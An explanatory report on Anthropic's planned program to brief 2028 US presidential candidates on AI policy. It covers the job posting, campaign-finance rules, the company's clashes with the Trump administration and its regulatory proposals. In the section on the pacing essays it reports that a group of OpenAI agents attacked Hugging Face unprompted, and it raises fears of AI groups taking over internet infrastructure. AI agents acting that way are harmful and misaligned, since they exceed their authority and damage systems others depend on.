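# Anthropic's program to engage the 2028 US presidential candidates

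## What was reported in October 2026, and the background to it

The artificial intelligence company Anthropic plans to offer briefings on AI and AI policy to candidates from both parties in the 2028 US presidential election, and to their advisers. The plan became public through a job advertisement, and almost everything known about it comes from that document.

The advertisement, Anthropic's *Political Programs Lead* (2026), appeared on the jobs site Daybook on October 2, 2026. Anthropic wants one person, based in Washington at a salary of $295,000 to $345,000, to build and run its political programs. The posting lists 13 duties, the first of which is presidential engagement. The lead would map the likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations, and plan for the party platforms,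 the conventions and the transition to a new administration. Most of the other duties don't concern the presidency. They include briefing candidates in federal, state and local races, organizing supporters in priority states and districts, running the company's political giving day to day, and recommending which candidates to support. The last duty is to "hire and manage a small team as the programs grow".

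Six days later, the business magazine Fortune covered the posting in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026), which described an in-house team that would work directly with presidential candidates. That is a fair account of where the plan is heading, but it makes the program sound further along than the posting does. Anthropic gives no budget or start date and tells applicants that they will do much of the early work themselves. The lead will report to the head of Political Programs, Campaigns & Coalitions, who is in charge of political strategy and works on it with the company's leadership.

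Before the October posting, Anthropic had already advertised for a manager to run the daily operations of AnthroPAC, its employee-funded political committee, along with its other political giving. The presidential work is the new part of the job, and the company seems to take it seriously, since it would prefer someone with 12 or more years in politics and senior national experience, such as on a presidential campaign.

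Forlini noted that technology companies routinely lobby, and that OpenAI was hiring a congressional lead at the time. Some experts found a formal program for presidential candidates unusual. Bruce Freed, president of the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, said that companies usually deal with campaigns through their government affairs staff and that he had not seen engagement this formalized. He saw it as an effort "aimed at shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Katie Harbath, who runs the technology policy firm Anchor Change, saw it as the start of a relationship with whoever is in the White House in 2029. *Anthropic creates team for U.S. presidential candidates*, UA.News' summary of the Fortune story, reported that Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wanted Anthropic to explain the program in more detail. He believes the public needs to understand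 where informing politicians ends and corporate influence begins.

These are outsiders' interpretations of a job advertisement, and Freed's contains two charges, that Anthropic wants to stave off regulation and that it wants to shape it. The first is hard to reconcile with the chief executive's public calls for regulation, but the second is consistent with them, since a company that wants rules may well want particular ones. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. No news outlet appears to have reported a hire by early December 2026, and the posting remains the company's only known public statement about the program.

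### The company and the channels for political money

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that it sells to businesses, public bodies and individual users. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Daniela Amodei is its president. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Unlike its main rivals, it has pressed for stricter rules on AI.

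A US corporation may not give its own money to a candidate for federal office. Companies and their staff therefore take part in elections through separate organizations, and three kinds matter here.

A company's political action committee (PAC), known in law as a separate segregated fund, can give limited amounts of money directly to candidates. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but the money the PAC gives to federal candidates must come from voluntary personal contributions, chiefly by employees, who may each contribute at most $5,000 a year. On April 3, 2026, Anthropic registered its own PAC, AnthroPAC, with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law.

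A super PAC, by contrast, may take unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend them on advertising for or against a candidate, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the FEC. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI politics, favors light regulation. Its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

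A 501(c)(4) organization is an advocacy nonprofit. It too may accept unlimited corporate money, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors to the public. It may campaign on issues, and for candidates as long as elections are not its main activity. Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to one such group, Public First Action, which favors AI safeguards, and has since given it a total of $40 million. Public First Action also has an affiliated super PAC, as Birnbaum showed, so one political effort can use both sets of rules.

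In the presidential engagement program, company staff would talk to campaigns without giving them money, so it fits none of these categories. But the person running the program would also manage AnthroPAC's day-to-day giving and help recommend recipients, and much of the unease about the plan comes from that combination of roles.

### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Friction between Anthropic and the White House goes back at least to May 2025. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025) that the company was then lobbying members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The bill was a key part of the administration's AI policy. White House officials also complained that Anthropic had hired several people from the Biden administration, though it employed former Republican staff as well. That complaint is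 relevant context for the October posting's repeated emphasis on "both parties".

The open break came early in 2026 over a Pentagon contract. The military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!", as quoted in CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which allows the department to keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. He issued the formal determination on March 3, four days after announcing it publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

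Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which issued conflicting rulings. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares them. On August 27, a federal district court in California struck down the designation under the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. That court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

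On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that it doesn't require hostile intent. The majority judges thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. They attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

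The California injunction still blocks the first designation, but the second lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove Claude from defense work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

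While the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic's relations with the rest of the administration improved and then worsened. On April 17 Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). But on June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is unusually good at exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version of it with extra safeguards for public use.

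The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for its customers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traced the order to Amazon, which had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other companies' public models had similar ones. That month, Trump told Axios (2026) that Anthropic had been a threat to national security but that he did not want to shut it down.

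The department let selected organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for releasing future models. Tom Brown, a co-founder, had led the talks and became the company's most visible representative in Washington. In August Anthropic added a chief global affairs officer, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that his duties include relations with the US government. The company was therefore already adding political staff when the October posting appeared.

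The policy dispute escalated in September. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for government regulation and slower development of the most advanced systems. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make the technology safer. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and SpaceXAI's head, Elon Musk, quickly embraced the essay. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. According to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, he wrote two days after the essay that his presidency was the only safety guardrail AI needed.

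Amodei and Trump had dinner on September 27, their first private meeting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to meet Trump with AI safety concern rising* (2026) had reported beforehand that they would meet. The first reports of the dinner did not describe the conversation.

On September 29 Trump, Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out, though the text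 allows that the steps might one day become law. Amodei was guarded, saying that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The job posting appeared three days later. It mentions none of these disputes, and the timing alone does not show that they prompted the program. The disputes do show how much a president's decisions can affect the company. The executive branch blacklisted Anthropic and forced its best models off the market for more than two weeks without a new law from Congress. When Amodei asked for regulation, the president offered a voluntary accord instead. A successor taking office in January 2029 could continue or reverse much of this just as quickly. That gives the company a strong reason to get to know the candidates early, whether its main aim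 is the one in the posting, that they should understand "the technology and the case for governing it well", or closer to what Freed suspects.

### The public offering of shares

When Fortune ran its story, Anthropic was still preparing to go public, at a value that Forlini put at up to $2 trillion. The company priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the value at the offer price as about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with all potential shares counted. The $2 trillion in its title counts all potential shares at the opening price.

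Anthropic still depends on Washington after the offering. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and federal decisions on chips, energy and data centers will affect what that money buys. The new shareholders have gained little say over the company's politics, including the presidential program, because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

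## How the presidential engagement program is meant to run

Anthropic's job posting lists the program's tasks, from mapping the candidates to planning for the transition, but gives no dates for them. The tasks follow the order of a presidential campaign, and the parties have already set much of the 2028 calendar, so it is possible to work out roughly when each task would happen, who in a campaign would have to agree to it, and what could go wrong.

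### The calendar

The Democratic dates are the firmest. On August 15, 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) approved six states to vote first, beginning with South Carolina on January 22, 2028, according to *DNC Votes to Officially Select Early States for 2028* (2026), a post on Frontloading HQ, a blog about nomination rules. The other states cannot vote before March 7, Super Tuesday, when many states vote. The party plans 12 debates, the first in June and July 2027 and the last in March 2028, according to Truthout's *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility*. The DNC has set its convention for August 7 to 10, 2028. Boston, Denver and Philadelphia were competing to host it as of mid-November, according to KUNC's *Nation's top Democrats gather in Denver to chart course for future* (2026).

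Republicans approved the order of their early contests on September 10, 2026: Iowa, New Hampshire, Nevada, South Carolina. Their rules give no exact dates for these contests, according to Frontloading HQ's *Nevada a part of both parties' early state lineups for 2028* (2026). Their convention will be in Houston, according to PBS's *Democrats narrow their list of 2028 presidential convention sites* (2026). Ballot Access News' *Democratic Presidential Convention to be August 7-10, 2028* says the Republican convention is expected later in August than the Democratic one, because the party that holds the White House traditionally nominates second.

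The last election is the best guide to the transition. In 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices, was due to offer the major candidates office space and support within three business days of the last convention and to sign agreements with them by September 1, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *2024 Transition Timeline*.

The right-hand column of this table is an inference from the order of Anthropic's tasks.

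| Date | Event | Likely task for the program |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Many candidates explore a run and declare | Mapping the fields, first briefings |
| June and July 2027 | First Democratic debates | Briefings for candidates and policy staff |
| January 22, 2028 | Democratic primary in South Carolina | Briefings and executives' meetings |
| February 2028 | Democratic primaries in Nevada (1), New Hampshire (8), New Mexico (15), Michigan (22) and Virginia (29) | The same, with a shrinking field |
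| Early 2028, dates open | Republican contests in Iowa, New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina | The same |
| March 7, 2028 | Super Tuesday | Platform planning |
| June 24, 2028 | Deadline for Democrats to choose delegates | Platform planning |
| July 1, 2028 | Last day for Democratic delegations to elect platform committee members | Platform planning |
| August 7–10, 2028 | Democratic convention | Convention work |
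| Probably later in August 2028 | Republican convention | Convention work |
| Late August to September 2028 | Government support for transition teams begins | Transition planning |
| November 7, 2028 | Election day | Transition planning |
| January 20, 2029 | Inauguration | Program's cycle ends |

Some of the early dates may move. New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the first primary, and Axios' *Dem panel taps S. Carolina for first 2028 primary* (2026) says New Hampshire or Iowa might defy the party. Under the DNC's *2028 Delegate Selection Rules for the Democratic National Convention*, a state that votes too early loses all its pledged delegates and owes a $270,000 fine, and the party chair must bar candidates who campaign there from the debates.

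Anthropic's schedule is tightest at the beginning. A lead who started in January 2027 would have about five months before the first Democratic debates, where moderators may well ask about AI.

### Mapping the fields

For the mapping, the lead would need to research who may run, who advises them on technology and the economy, and what they have already said or done about AI. This would produce a list of people to approach and some idea of who at Anthropic should approach them. The research doesn't require any campaign's agreement, and most campaigns would not know it was happening.

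The list of Democratic candidates alone will be long. Shad Murib, the party's Colorado chair, said he had heard of nearly two dozen people interested in running, according to Bordelon's *National Democrats descend upon Denver for two-day convention after midterms*. The party has neither an incumbent nor a clear front-runner, as PBS's *Democrats select South Carolina for their first 2028 presidential nominating contest* noted. The Republican nomination is open too, since the Constitution bars Trump from a third term.

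Anthropic wants to reach "every serious candidate" but has published no test of who is serious. The DNC has a test for its own purposes, under which its chair decides whether a person plans to seek the nomination and has established substantial support. A loose standard would commit a very small team to dozens of campaigns, while a strict one would favor people who are already well known. Under a strict standard, Anthropic might not meet a candidate who gains support late until that campaign has settled its AI policy.

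The map would also be useful for other work. Anthropic separately asks the lead for "political intelligence", a current read of races, committees, states and the presidential fields, to inform the leadership's decisions and help the government relations teams plan. The lead also helps recommend who should receive PAC money. Unless the company keeps these tasks separate, what the lead learns while arranging briefings could influence lobbying and donations. Anthropic promises to maintain the separations that campaign finance, lobbying and ethics rules require, and says it holds itself to a higher standard than the law, but it has not explained what that standard means here.

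### Briefings "on equal terms"

Anthropic would contribute staff time, expertise and written material to the briefings, probably including its own proposals for regulating AI. The campaign would decide whether to accept a briefing, who would attend, and how to use the information. The policy director usually makes these decisions in a large campaign, but in a small, early one they may fall to a longtime aide who handles every policy subject.

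Campaign policy aides are a good reason to start early. A candidate with hardly any policy staff in the spring of 2027 still needs a position on AI by the summer. Candidates tend to keep the first usable one, because it goes into a speech and then onto the website, and rivals and reporters hold them to it. When a campaign folds, its policy staff often join another, and some of the winner's advisers take jobs in the new administration. An adviser briefed while working for a candidate who drops out before Iowa may therefore still end up in the White House.

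Anthropic would like applicants to understand how campaigns make policy, and how the early contests and the party platform influence candidates' promises. This fits a little awkwardly with the word "education", since it implies that Anthropic is interested in what candidates promise as well as what they understand.

Anthropic has not defined "on equal terms", the main safeguard in the plan. It could mean that every campaign gets the same invitation, the same material, the same number of hours, or the same access to Dario Amodei. Even identical invitations could produce a lopsided program. A Republican who wants Trump's support has reason to be wary of meeting a company that the administration has fought in court, and a Democrat may not want to be seen with a $1 trillion technology company. To judge whether Anthropic had treated the campaigns equally, an outsider would need to know whom it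 invited, who accepted and who came to the meetings. The lead's duties include reporting on the programs as part of the company's public disclosure, but Anthropic has not committed to publishing those details.

A new Democratic debate rule complicates the program. To qualify, candidates must sign a pledge not to ask super PACs or 501(c)(4) organizations to spend on their behalf, and they must denounce certain ads that such groups buy for them anyway. *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (Schneid, 2026) points out that the groups themselves can keep spending. The restrictions that Truthout describes concern spending, so an ordinary policy briefing appears to fall outside them. But Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization. If that group advertised for a Democrat in the primary, the candidate might have to denounce its ads while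 taking briefings from Anthropic.

### Preparing the executives

Before an executive meets a candidate, the lead would brief the executive on what the candidate has said about AI, who will be in the room, what they are likely to ask and which subjects to avoid. Legal and outside counsel would help design these contacts, and the Policy and Communications teams would help keep them consistent with the company's public positions. The campaign controls the candidate's time, which is the scarcer resource, so it may well insist on meeting the chief executive even when a researcher could answer the questions better.

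These meetings carry more risk than staff briefings. An executive there to explain the technology may end up asking for something, especially when the company has a court case or contract pending with the government. The meetings are also hard to keep private. The press knew about Amodei's September dinner with Trump before it took place. And Anthropic must work with the current administration until January 2029, so a friendly meeting with one of its opponents could hurt the company in Washington long before that opponent has any power to help or harm it.

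### Platform, conventions and transition

The DNC's rules show where a company could try to influence a platform. The party chair consults the head of the platform committee, then appoints 15 people to a drafting group. Each presidential candidate may add one nonvoting representative. The full committee has 187 members: 25 party leaders and elected officials, whom the chair nominates, and 162 members from the states and territories. State delegations elect those 162 in proportion to the candidates' support, and must choose from names the candidates submit. A candidate has to submit only one name per seat, so the campaigns largely decide who fills these seats. Members with a quarter of the committee's votes can demand a minority report to the convention.

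Like anyone else, Anthropic may send the committee a written statement and ask to testify at a hearing. Persuading a campaign's policy staff would probably achieve more, because the campaign chooses committee members and has its own person in the drafting room. Anthropic would have to do this by the spring of 2028, well before the convention opens.

The program might have little effect. A platform does not bind a president, and in 2020 the Republicans did not write a new one. The conventions are mainly a chance to meet delegates, officials and advisers in one place. Anthropic does not describe what it would do there.

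The transition matters more, because that is when a campaign's promises become appointments and early decisions. Federal support begins months before the election, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* explains, and a career official at the GSA acts as the government's liaison to the major candidates. Each nominee decides who runs their transition team and whose advice it takes. Anthropic could offer briefings or papers to both teams, though the losing team will dissolve in November.

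Some of these contacts would become public. Transition teams that accept government offices and services must disclose outside contributions and name the people they send into federal agencies, along with who pays them, according to the Center for Presidential Transition (2020). An Anthropic employee on such a team would appear in the record, but a paper the company emailed to the team might not. These requirements don't apply to teams that decline the help, and Trump's team declined the GSA's offices and services in 2024.

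### Whether early commitments last

Engaging the candidates makes more sense if what they say in 2027 affects what the winner does as president in 2029. Political scientists have studied this question by checking individual pledges. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Thomson, Royed and colleagues ran the largest comparison, covering more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States. They searched party programs for commitments specific enough to test, then checked whether each was fulfilled after the election. Many governing parties were highly likely to keep their pledges, contrary to the common view that parties break them, and parties that governed alone did best.

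US presidents keep 67% of their campaign promises on average, according to a FiveThirtyEight tally of studies from half a century, reported in The Week's *Presidents keep more campaign promises than you might think*. The Week adds that people disagree about what counts as "kept".

Neither result gives the odds that a president will keep a promise about AI. Candidates mostly promise things they already want to do and expect to be able to do, so a high rate of kept promises doesn't prove that promising changed anything. An average can also hide big differences between easy and hard pledges, and this research dates from before AI was a campaign issue.

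Research on broken promises may be more relevant. *Better a Broken Promise than None at All?*, a conference paper from April 2026, surveyed reversals of presidents' foreign policy pledges and found two main causes. The more common was that presidents inherited unresolved problems, and the other was unexpected events. Both seem likely in AI policy. The export controls of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. A position that a candidate adopts in the spring of 2027 has to hold through almost two years of such events before the inauguration.

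That lends some support to what Katie Harbath told Forlini, that Anthropic is starting a relationship with the next White House. If events make a promise outdated, it would help Anthropic to already know the people who will revise it. Her reading would also explain why the company wants to brief every serious candidate in both parties, since nobody can know in 2027 who will win. It fits equally well with Anthropic's stated aim of informing candidates and with a wish for influence.

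### A hypothetical governor

In a hypothetical case, a Democratic governor is considering running for president in February 2027. An aide is collecting advice on a dozen subjects, and Anthropic's lead offers a briefing. Two staff members attend. They ask mostly about jobs and the price of electricity near data centers, and only at the end about dangerous models. That same month, the state legislature is debating an AI bill, and Anthropic's State and Local team is lobbying the governor's office about it. The governor is now both a candidate to educate and an official to lobby, so Anthropic's lawyers have to decide what the two teams may tell each other.

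The governor declares in April and meets an Anthropic executive in May. At a July debate, a moderator asks whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, and the governor says yes. That fall, the campaign's policy director turns the answer into two paragraphs for the website, calling for independent testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. By then the director has also heard from unions, academics and rival companies and has borrowed from several of them, so nobody could say with confidence how much of the text goes back to Anthropic.

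By April 2028 the governor has nearly won the nomination. The campaign submits names for the platform committee and sends the policy director to the drafting group. The director argues for both paragraphs but has no vote. The party adopts the testing requirement and drops the power to block a release.

At the end of August, the governor's transition team moves into government offices. One of the two staff members from the first briefing is now assigned to write the team's memo on AI. Anthropic sends a paper, as do many others. If the governor wins, the memo's author may be working in the White House in January 2029 and will already know who to call at Anthropic. If the governor loses, the company has spent some staff time and knows a few more Democratic advisers.

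### The job and how it grew

The lead will divide their time between the presidential program and 12 other duties, including briefings for other candidates, political giving and political intelligence. The lead would also organize both ordinary supporters and influential local figures, and recommend whom to support using written criteria on AI safety and democratic governance. They would build relationships with senior figures in both parties, help the head of the function advise Anthropic's leadership on political risk, and design education and events for employees who choose to take part in politics. The remaining four duties are to clear every program with the lawyers, work with the Federal, State and Local, Policy and Communications teams, report on results, and hire staff.

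That is a lot for one person, so the presidential work may get too little time. The formal requirements are modest. Applicants must have run at least one political program or budget and been responsible for its results, know the rules on corporate political activity, and have advised senior executives. The 12 years of experience and the background in national politics are preferred but not required.

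The lead would join a political operation that Anthropic has been expanding all year. In February, Anthropic advertised for a policy campaign manager, preferably someone who had run issue or political campaigns. Another posting from early 2026 was for someone to build relationships with House Democrats. The earlier posting most similar to the October one is *Political Programs Manager* (2026), which Anthropic published on April 15, 12 days after it registered AnthroPAC.

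| | Manager, April 2026 | Lead, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $230,000 | $295,000 to $345,000 |
| Experience | At least 7 years running a PAC, political giving or fundraising | 12 or more years in politics preferred |
| Main work | AnthroPAC's operations, fundraising and legal compliance | Programs for candidates, supporters and employees, plus all political giving |
| Presidential candidates | Not mentioned | First duty on the list |
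| Organizing supporters | Not mentioned | In priority states and districts |

The April job mostly involved administering political contributions. The manager would track contributions, file reports, raise funds from employees and serve as the main staff member for AnthroPAC's bipartisan steering committee and advisory board. The manager would also identify priority races and recommend contributions, but always in support of the government relations team. The October job is broader. The lead would head political programs and set strategy with the company's leadership, with giving as one part of the work. The October posting does not make clear whether the lead would supervise the manager or take over the manager's work.

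## What candidates would be told, and where education becomes advocacy

No briefing materials for the presidential engagement program appear to be public. Anthropic may not have written any yet, since in October it was still looking for someone to run the program. But the company has published a good deal about what it wants governments to do, and its staff are unlikely to tell candidates something very different in private. Anthropic's *Policy* page features four documents: an overview of why policy must move faster, a plan for regulating the most powerful models, a plan for helping workers, and a paper on competition with China.

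Anthropic has also addressed candidates directly. When it announced its second gift to Public First Action in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "policymakers and candidates" needed to propose measures against AI's risks. It called its own regulatory plan the strongest from any leading AI company or policymaker, so a briefing would most likely center on that plan.

Staff would cover the technology before the policy. They could explain that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, or use the company's data on how people use Claude at work. They might also demonstrate the model. In a 2025 posting for a different job, Anthropic suggested "interactive Claude policy demonstrations" for important contacts as one way to increase its influence on policy. A campaign without technical staff would learn from such a session, but the session would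 also be a product demonstration.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic released the regulatory plan, its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), in June and wrote it mainly for the US federal government. The rules would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total calculation) to train, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

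Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, objects that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress also used the 10²⁵ figure, while California and New York set thresholds ten times higher. A low threshold could cover many smaller developers, though the revenue and spending test in the framework itself would exclude them.

Covered developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge those dangers, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that they had followed it. They would also have to publish a report on their tests of any new model that was materially more capable than the last or less well protected.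 At least every six months, they would publish a broader risk assessment that covered models they use only internally. They would have 15 days to tell the government about a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would need to engage at least one outside evaluator, with no financial interest in the company, to check its work. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, use the company's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review that could contradict the company's conclusions. Anthropic admits that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist. It also expects some companies to seek out lenient ones, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random in important cases.

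Developers would have to protect their models against outside attackers and insiders, test those defenses regularly, and report the results to the government. The agency in charge could seek civil penalties from developers that skipped evaluations, published no safety framework, or failed to report incidents. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Employees who reported problems in good faith would have legal protection.

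Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model and offers lawmakers several options. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale poses a significant risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixes the problem or, in an extreme case, restrict use of the model already on sale. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for any of these remedies, while allowing temporary emergency orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them.

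Another optional limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. If the developer and the evaluator both called a model safe and the agency's experts disagreed, the agency could act only if it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or short of time or access. A candidate could reasonably ask for the agency to have more power, and another could think even this too much power for a government that had recently forced Anthropic's own models off the market.

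The plan is still stricter than the one OpenAI proposed eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two and points out that the evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's version. It likens Anthropic's regime to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

Candidates would also need a view on preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. Anthropic would let Congress displace state rules only on the specific safety functions that a federal law covered, and only if that law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Preemption was already under discussion when the job posting appeared. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington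 block unsafe models*). A briefing on the framework would therefore bear on legislation that some candidates might vote on.

### The pacing essays

Since June, Amodei has gone further than the framework. In September, he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

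Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. The other two proposals need cooperation, and Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without the government's support.

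On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The June framework dealt mainly with models in use. Under the November outline, developers would also have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could stop either step. An agency would set the capability level at which a model needed stronger safeguards, and could block a model that lacked them even if no disaster was imminent.

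The speed limit, the most novel part, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would put into law. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

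Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects criticism that all this is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, in which case approving models one at a time could legitimize dangerous work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, because the technology has benefits, and because he thinks AI can be built safely.

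In the November essay, Amodei promised that passing as much of his plan as possible would be one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, liked much of the essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal AI safety bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock had the impression that Anthropic now regards its support for the draft as a mistake, but he does not find that explanation plausible.

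Within six months, Anthropic published a framework, reportedly lobbied for something weaker, and then asked for something stronger. A presidential campaign's policy director would need to know which of these the company would support if it came to a vote.

### China and export controls

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. Anthropic's reply is based on the supply of advanced chips. The company discusses that supply at length in *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), a paper from May that describes two possible states of the world in the election year.

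In the better scenario, the United States has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to write the rules for AI. In the worse scenario, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, sell cheap systems around the world, and supply the Chinese state with better tools for repression and cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, which is closer to the worse scenario. It bases its case for optimism on one analysis, which projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

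Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's small supply of good chips would suggest. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, to Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large quantities of another model's answers. Current US law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The company therefore wants stronger enforcement, limits on foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, a law that makes hostile distillation clearly illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad. In November Amodei endorsed the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

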